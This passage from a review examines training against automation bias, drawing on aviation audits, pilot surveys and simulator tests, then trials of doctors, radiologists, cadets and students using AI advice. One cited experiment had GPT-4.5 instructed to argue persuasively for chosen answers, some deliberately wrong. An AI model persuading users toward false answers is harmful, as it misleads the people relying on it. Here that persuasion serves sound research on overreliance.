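Auditors found less measurement in US airline training. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) examined nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Only 5 of the 19 initial simulator training plans it reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered monitoring in crew resource management courses, which teach leadership and teamwork in the cockpit. The auditors thought this inadequate because these courses teach little about dividing attention between tasks.

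FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring except by listening for callouts. A callout shows that a pilot has noticed something, but a silent pilot may be checking carefully or not at all. Experts suggested other measures, including whether pilots detect a change in the autopilot's settings or a deviation from the flight path.

None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to practise flying by hand. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. A pilot who conducted tests for the FAA said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test to reduce the risk of a mistake. An examiner who allows this learns little about the pilots' manual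 skill.

The inspector general asked the FAA to define metrics for monitoring and to set standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to maintain their manual skills. The FAA rejected metrics as a basis for training but promised guidance on monitoring duties by the end of January 2017. On manual flying, it pointed to its 2013 training rule, which airlines did not have to follow until 2019. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's exercises would be enough and left both recommendations open.

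Congress then took up the first recommendation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016 required the FAA to develop metrics or measurable tasks that airlines could use to evaluate monitoring. It also required a process to verify that airlines trained pilots to monitor automation and to fly without it.

The FAA expanded its advice on monitoring duties in 2017. The inspector general reported in *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (July 2022) that the agency still did not require airlines to have a policy on the use of automation. Of the 29 countries that answered the auditors' survey, 22 required one. The inspector general planned a separate audit of how the FAA sets training requirements for US airlines.

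The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management partly provides the measurable tasks that Congress wanted, since an examiner could score the callouts it recommends. But inspectors already relied on callouts in 2016, and the circular is not binding.

### What pilots told IATA

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, surveyed pilots in 2019 about their employers' policies and their own habits (date from Thomas, 2021, *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*). In IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), 1,881 of 5,241 pilots (36%) said their airline's policy allowed and supported manual flying "without any limitations".

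Some of the other 64% may also have worked for airlines that supported hand flying. When IATA asked whether policy supported it within specific limits, 69% said yes. Most airlines have at least the aircraft manufacturer's limits, so a pilot at a supportive airline could reasonably answer no to the first question. On a later question, 2,358 of 4,044 pilots (58%) said their airline encouraged hand flying when weather, traffic and workload allowed, and 1,238 (31%) said its policy was to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and disengage it as late as possible.

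The 36% also depends on who answered. Among pilots based in Europe, 57% reported support without limits, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. Only 4% of those who gave a region were in North America. IATA did not draw a random sample, and the number of respondents fell from 5,650 at the start to about 3,400 on many later questions.

Some of those later questions are more directly about deference to automation. Of 3,452 pilots, 37% said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot. Their reasons included tiredness, bad weather, company policy, fear of punishment and lack of confidence in their own flying. The last reason supports the CAA's view that pilots who are out of practice are less willing to take over.

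IATA also asked pilots what they would prefer to do if they lost track of the situation with the autopilot on. Most (79%) would keep the automation engaged, and the rest would disengage all of it. The question left out Vanderburgh's option of stepping down one level, which one pilot commented they would prefer. Of the pilots who explained why they would keep the automation on, 96% said it would reduce their workload and 6% said they lacked confidence in flying by hand (they could give more than one reason). Leaving the autopilot on is not deference if the pilot uses the time to work out where the aircraft is and what it is doing, but a questionnaire can't show whether pilots do that.

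Pilots' ratings of their own skill are a poor substitute for a test. In the survey, 68% of pilots rated their manual flying good or very good, and fewer than 4% rated it weak or insufficient. IATA noted that these ratings were higher than the grades airlines gave pilots in training.

### Flight data and cockpit observation

Many airlines download data from their aircraft after ordinary flights and use software to flag flights that exceeded set limits, for example by approaching too fast. These data could show how crews use automation when nothing goes wrong, which Vanderburgh's analysis of accidents and incidents could not. Yet only two of the nine airlines in the Office of Inspector General's 2016 audit had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials said that pilots used it for 90% of flight time, but that no industry-wide analysis had confirmed this.

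Flight data show what the aircraft did and when the autopilot was on, but not what the pilots looked at. If the automation is working, the record looks much the same whether the crew checks every mode change or none. An analyst could learn more by measuring how long the crew takes to correct the aircraft when it leaves its intended path, but a slow correction might be due to a busy cockpit or an instruction from air traffic control that the recorder did not capture.

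Using the data to discipline pilots can also make them rely more on automation. Several pilots told IATA that they avoided hand flying because a deviation could bring a warning letter or a call from management. One said that colleagues always used the autopilot from 200 feet after take-off until 500 feet before landing. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes the same fear in another survey. An airline that punishes small deviations may therefore see its flight data improve as pilots lose practice. IATA recommends that airlines use the data to find and correct weaknesses without punishing pilots.

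In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the crew's errors and whether the crew catches them. The observer can hear callouts and see some cross-checks, but can't tell whether a pilot who looks at a display has taken in what it shows. Pilots are more likely to behave normally if the airline promises not to punish them for what the observer reports, though they still know that someone is watching.

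The FAA circular's figure for unnoticed errors (44%) comes closer to measuring deference to automation than anything in the audits, because a check could have caught those errors. However, it includes the pilots' own mistakes and does not compare trained crews with untrained ones, so it can't show whether a course reduced deference.

### Planting faults in routine checks

None of these sources isolates deference, but some of them already collect data in a way that a better test could use.

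| Source | What it measures | What it leaves unknown about deference |
|---|---|---|
| Navy course totals | Hours taught | Whether officers check aids more afterwards |
| Navy tests of 2018 and 2019 | Competence at ship driving | Whether officers notice a false position |
| Inspector general's 2016 audit | Training content, airline policy and FAA oversight | How pilots behave |
| IATA survey | Opinions and reported policy | Whether pilots do what they report |
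| Flight data | Conduct, from the aircraft's path and use of automation | What pilots checked |
| Cockpit observation | Conduct, including callouts and visible cross-checks | How crews respond to faults that seldom occur |

Airlines could measure deference to automation by planting faults in the simulator sessions that pilots already attend. Some airlines collect "first look" data by having pilots fly a manoeuvre without a briefing, before they practise it. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study that used such data to test the instrument flying of 30 US airline pilots. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a scale where the FAA's standard was 4, although 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The same method would test monitoring if the unbriefed exercise included an automation fault.

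For example, the simulator could secretly change the altitude set in the autopilot by 1,000 feet, so that the aircraft would climb past its cleared altitude. The autopilot would appear to work normally, and the crew would catch the error only by comparing the setting with the clearance. On another flight, the flight management system could propose a turn towards the wrong beacon, as it did at Cali. The simulator would record whether the crew noticed, how long they took and how far the aircraft strayed. Eye-tracking equipment could record which displays they looked at first.

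The Navy could do the same in the simulator by shifting a ship's GPS position half a mile while leaving the radar picture and landmarks correct. Inspectors would record whether the officer of the deck compared the GPS position with the radar and landmarks before the ship reached shallow water.

Each fault needs a correct response under the operator's own procedures. A false engine-fire warning could be a poor choice for an airline that tells crews to treat every such warning as real, because a crew could fail the test by following the rules.

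To show whether a course also makes crews reject good guidance, the test needs flights on which the automation does something correct but odd, such as making an unusual change of route. If 300 crews in a row accepted correct guidance, the airline could be fairly confident that crews wrongly rejected it less than 1% of the time. A few dozen crews would be too small a sample to show this.

An airline could test a course by choosing at random which crews take it before the simulator check and which take it afterwards. Suppose 60% of untrained crews catch a planted fault and the course raises this to 70%. The airline would need about 360 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. That is too many for a small airline, but several could pool their results. The Navy already assesses over 1,500 officers a year, so it has enough people and would mainly need to add planted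 faults.

Crews would tell each other about the faults, so instructors would have to vary them. Experiencing a fault also trains a crew, as the Berlin experiments showed, so the comparison should use only each crew's first encounter. The results should not affect anyone's career, at least while the airline is evaluating the course, because pilots facing a pass-or-fail test have more reason to look for faults than they would on an ordinary flight.

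## Trials of training for people who use AI advice

Teaching people to check an automated aid helps only if they have something to check it against. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can look at the engine's temperature gauge, but a doctor often has no equivalent reading for checking a diagnosis from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training methods that work for alarms and autopilots may therefore fail with AI systems that write reports, suggest diagnoses or list targets.

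### How AI advice differs from an alarm

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's answer can be right in most places and wrong in one, or can concern a question that has no agreed answer. An engine-fire message, by contrast, is either right or wrong. People also miss language model errors that are easy to check. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, though looking the cases up would have exposed all six.

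The errors are also more varied. In the Berlin experiments, students who had experienced a failure of one function became warier of only that function. An autopilot has few enough functions that an instructor could stage a failure of each, but people use the same chatbot for arithmetic, law and medicine. If chatbot users also become warier of only the kind of error they have experienced, no course could cover every kind.

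People might also defer more to fluent, confident text than to a warning light. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Professionals defer to AI advice. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

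In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but they also showed a 7% rate of automation bias, counting only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct initial answer. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent but made the resulting errors larger. Neither experiment tested training.

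### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment often cited in favour of AI education. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

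After most of these judgments, respondents received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether to attribute the recommendation to an AI system or a human analyst, whether to describe the source as extensively tested, and whether the recommendation was right. They measured what respondents already knew about AI with two quiz questions and asked how much they had heard about AI and used it, but did not assign anyone to learn about it.

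| Measure of AI background | Changed answer after AI advice, lowest scorers | At the peak | Highest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant. People with a middling background changed their answers most often. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by suggesting that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make complete beginners more deferential by moving them from the bottom of the curve to its peak.

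But the curve combines responses to right and wrong advice, so it does not show deference clearly. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the aid well. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined 0-to-1 scale.

Respondents who were better at the task also deferred to the AI less. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. That gap is nearly as large as the one between respondents at the peak of the AI-background curve and those with the most AI background. Practice at identifying aircraft might therefore reduce deference about as much as lessons on AI, though this survey tested neither kind of training.

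### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. Every cadet receives some teaching about AI as well as military training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

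Other explanations fit at least as well. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can see the right answer have less need of advice, and five practice rounds are too few to adjust fully for this. The public was also tested in 2022, three years before the cadets. West Point selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

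In the same analysis, people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. This counts against AI teaching as the explanation, because if lessons about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer of these errors.

The study also doesn't show whether the cadets rejected more good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials they analysed. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, almost exactly match the number of *all* easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted people who were already right and agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice.

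The cadets did show one habit that a trainer would want to encourage, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still being tested. The young people in the public sample made almost no distinction between the two.

### Doctors who had already taken a course

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Because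 every physician had taken the course, the trial did not test the effect of training.

Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning and final diagnosis without knowing the physician's group. Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors affected only three of the six cases, so the loss on those three was probably about 28 points if scores on the other three did not change. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

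These results show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but not whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with the same limitation, since all 60 physicians had AI training.

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a change to the display. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases, again with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others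 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light gave the physicians a way they had lacked to see which recommendations deserved a closer look. That may explain why it helped when Skitka's constant "Verify" prompt did not. But the planted errors may have been unusually easy for other models to detect. Language models can make the same mistake, in which case the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who had learned to rely on it would be deferring to a second aid.

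### Teaching people about AI's weaknesses

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested LLMimic, a lesson in which people play the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards, the 141 people who took the lesson rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. Ratings of trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because the control material also discussed AI's limitations.

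Neither result provides much evidence about deference. Airline pilots who knew better still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, and Skitka's students deferred to an aid they underrated.

Another approach is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail, for example by telling them not to use it for linear equations. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023. Their lessons made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI system's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why this attempt had fallen short.

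The first possible reason was that the language model's errors had no pattern that people could be taught. Stringham and colleagues sorted questions by topic and looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least one time in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to expect errors on that topic would have no warning of the rest, almost nine in ten. Both models are now old, and if the trend has continued, current models' errors will be even harder to summarise in a lesson.

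A second possible reason was that the earlier study's software had described the failures badly. When Stringham and colleagues tested the software's method on known patterns, it did not identify them accurately. Users may therefore have learned misleading rules.

The third was the choice of outcome. In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that the lessons helped people predict when the language model would be wrong, but did not make people and the model more accurate together. This makes sense if people can recognise a question the model will probably get wrong but can't answer it themselves. A physician in that position can order another test or ask a colleague, so the lessons could be more useful in a hospital than in an online quiz.

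Some teachers already expose students to AI failures instead of describing them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that students on one such course at first accepted what the AI produced. They became frustrated after a failure with real consequences for their work, and by the end they trusted the AI mainly where they had verified its competence. The paper's author presents this as informal observation, and there was no comparison group. Students who use AI for a whole term may learn the same lesson without such a course.

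The paper also describes what a proper test would need. Researchers would randomly assign students to the course, a lecture on AI's limitations, or no teaching. They would measure the students' decisions after a delay, because similar training against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a refresher. They would also test whether students who have encountered one kind of AI error resist other kinds, a question on which the Berlin results were discouraging.

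### Practice with an adviser that is sometimes wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent of failure exposure for language models. The researchers randomly varied how often people saw an AI adviser fail, though they did not set out to test a course. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser, GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had chosen.

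On the first four questions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation the student learned the correct answer. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed with the student's first answer, and it was right for about half of the students.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Accepted wrong advice on the fifth | Accepted right advice on the fifth |
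|---|---|---|
| Always right | 96% (23 of 24) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Right half the time | 71% (15 of 21) | 87% (20 of 23) |
| Always wrong | about 75% | about 50% |

The right-hand column and the bottom row are calculated from the published totals, so the last two figures are approximate. The groups are also small. Still, the table has the two outcomes that most studies of training lack. Compared with a perfect record, a mixed record reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 24 points and of right advice by about 7. By the condition given earlier, this change reduces total errors if the adviser is wrong in more than about 22% of the cases where it contradicts the user. Even a very accurate adviser can be wrong that often in those cases, because a competent user will seldom disagree with it unless it is wrong.

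Students whose adviser had always been wrong did worst. They rejected about half of its right advice and accepted about three-quarters of its wrong advice. They knew it was unreliable, rating how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but could not tell which answers to reject. A trainer should probably mix good and bad advice so that trainees practise telling them apart, rather than just learning that the AI is bad.

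People needed feedback to learn which advisers to follow. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answers followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. For people who did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. In the Berlin simulator, a missed fault became obvious when the cabin went out of its safe range. But trainees may never notice a language model's error, and then they learn nothing from it, so an instructor who stages such errors has to reveal them afterwards.

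The experiment probably exaggerates how helpless people are against false advice. The students scored 49% on two-choice questions, no better than guessing, and they felt unsure about the fifth question. A specialist has more knowledge with which to judge advice, and an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to argue for a false answer.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also varied how often people saw an AI system fail. In the study, 577 people made diagrams with a system that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the system less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although people might reasonably see an error on an easy task as a worse sign. Use is a cruder outcome than the one in the table above,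 because people who use an AI system less may be rejecting its correct work as well as its errors.

### What armed forces require

Governments have committed to this kind of training without waiting for evidence that it works. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 draft text from a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons similarly calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate the bias. As Kahn and colleagues quote them, neither provision names a training method or a way to tell whether the training has worked.

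According to West Point's own documents, all cadets "develop core skills in human–machine teaming" and learn to use AI tools responsibly. The academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–25. Its aim is "justified confidence", which is close to calibrated reliance and means that an officer's expectations of a system should match its real accuracy.

Kahn and colleagues describe their comparison of cadets and the public as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The researchers ran it as a voluntary survey and did not test cadets before and after their AI teaching. West Point could run a better test with little extra effort. The 529 cadets they invited were all taking the same compulsory course, so the academy could randomly assign them to take the aircraft test before or after a block of AI teaching.

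The need for training is growing because AI lets much smaller teams select many more targets. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had a team of 20 use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, this team matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 staff. Each person on a smaller team has more AI output to check and fewer colleagues who might notice a mistake.

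In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

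The deaths are established, but AI's role in them is not. Even if the officials are right, the case does not show that training would have prevented the strike. If the intelligence was out of date, an analyst who checked the system's output against the same files would have found a match, much as the flight management system near Addis Ababa agreed with the faulty beacon feeding it. Only a newer image or another independent source would have exposed the mistake. If commanders ignored warnings, somebody had already done the checking, and the failure was in how the commanders responded. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when commanders order staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the order and not from the operator's bias.
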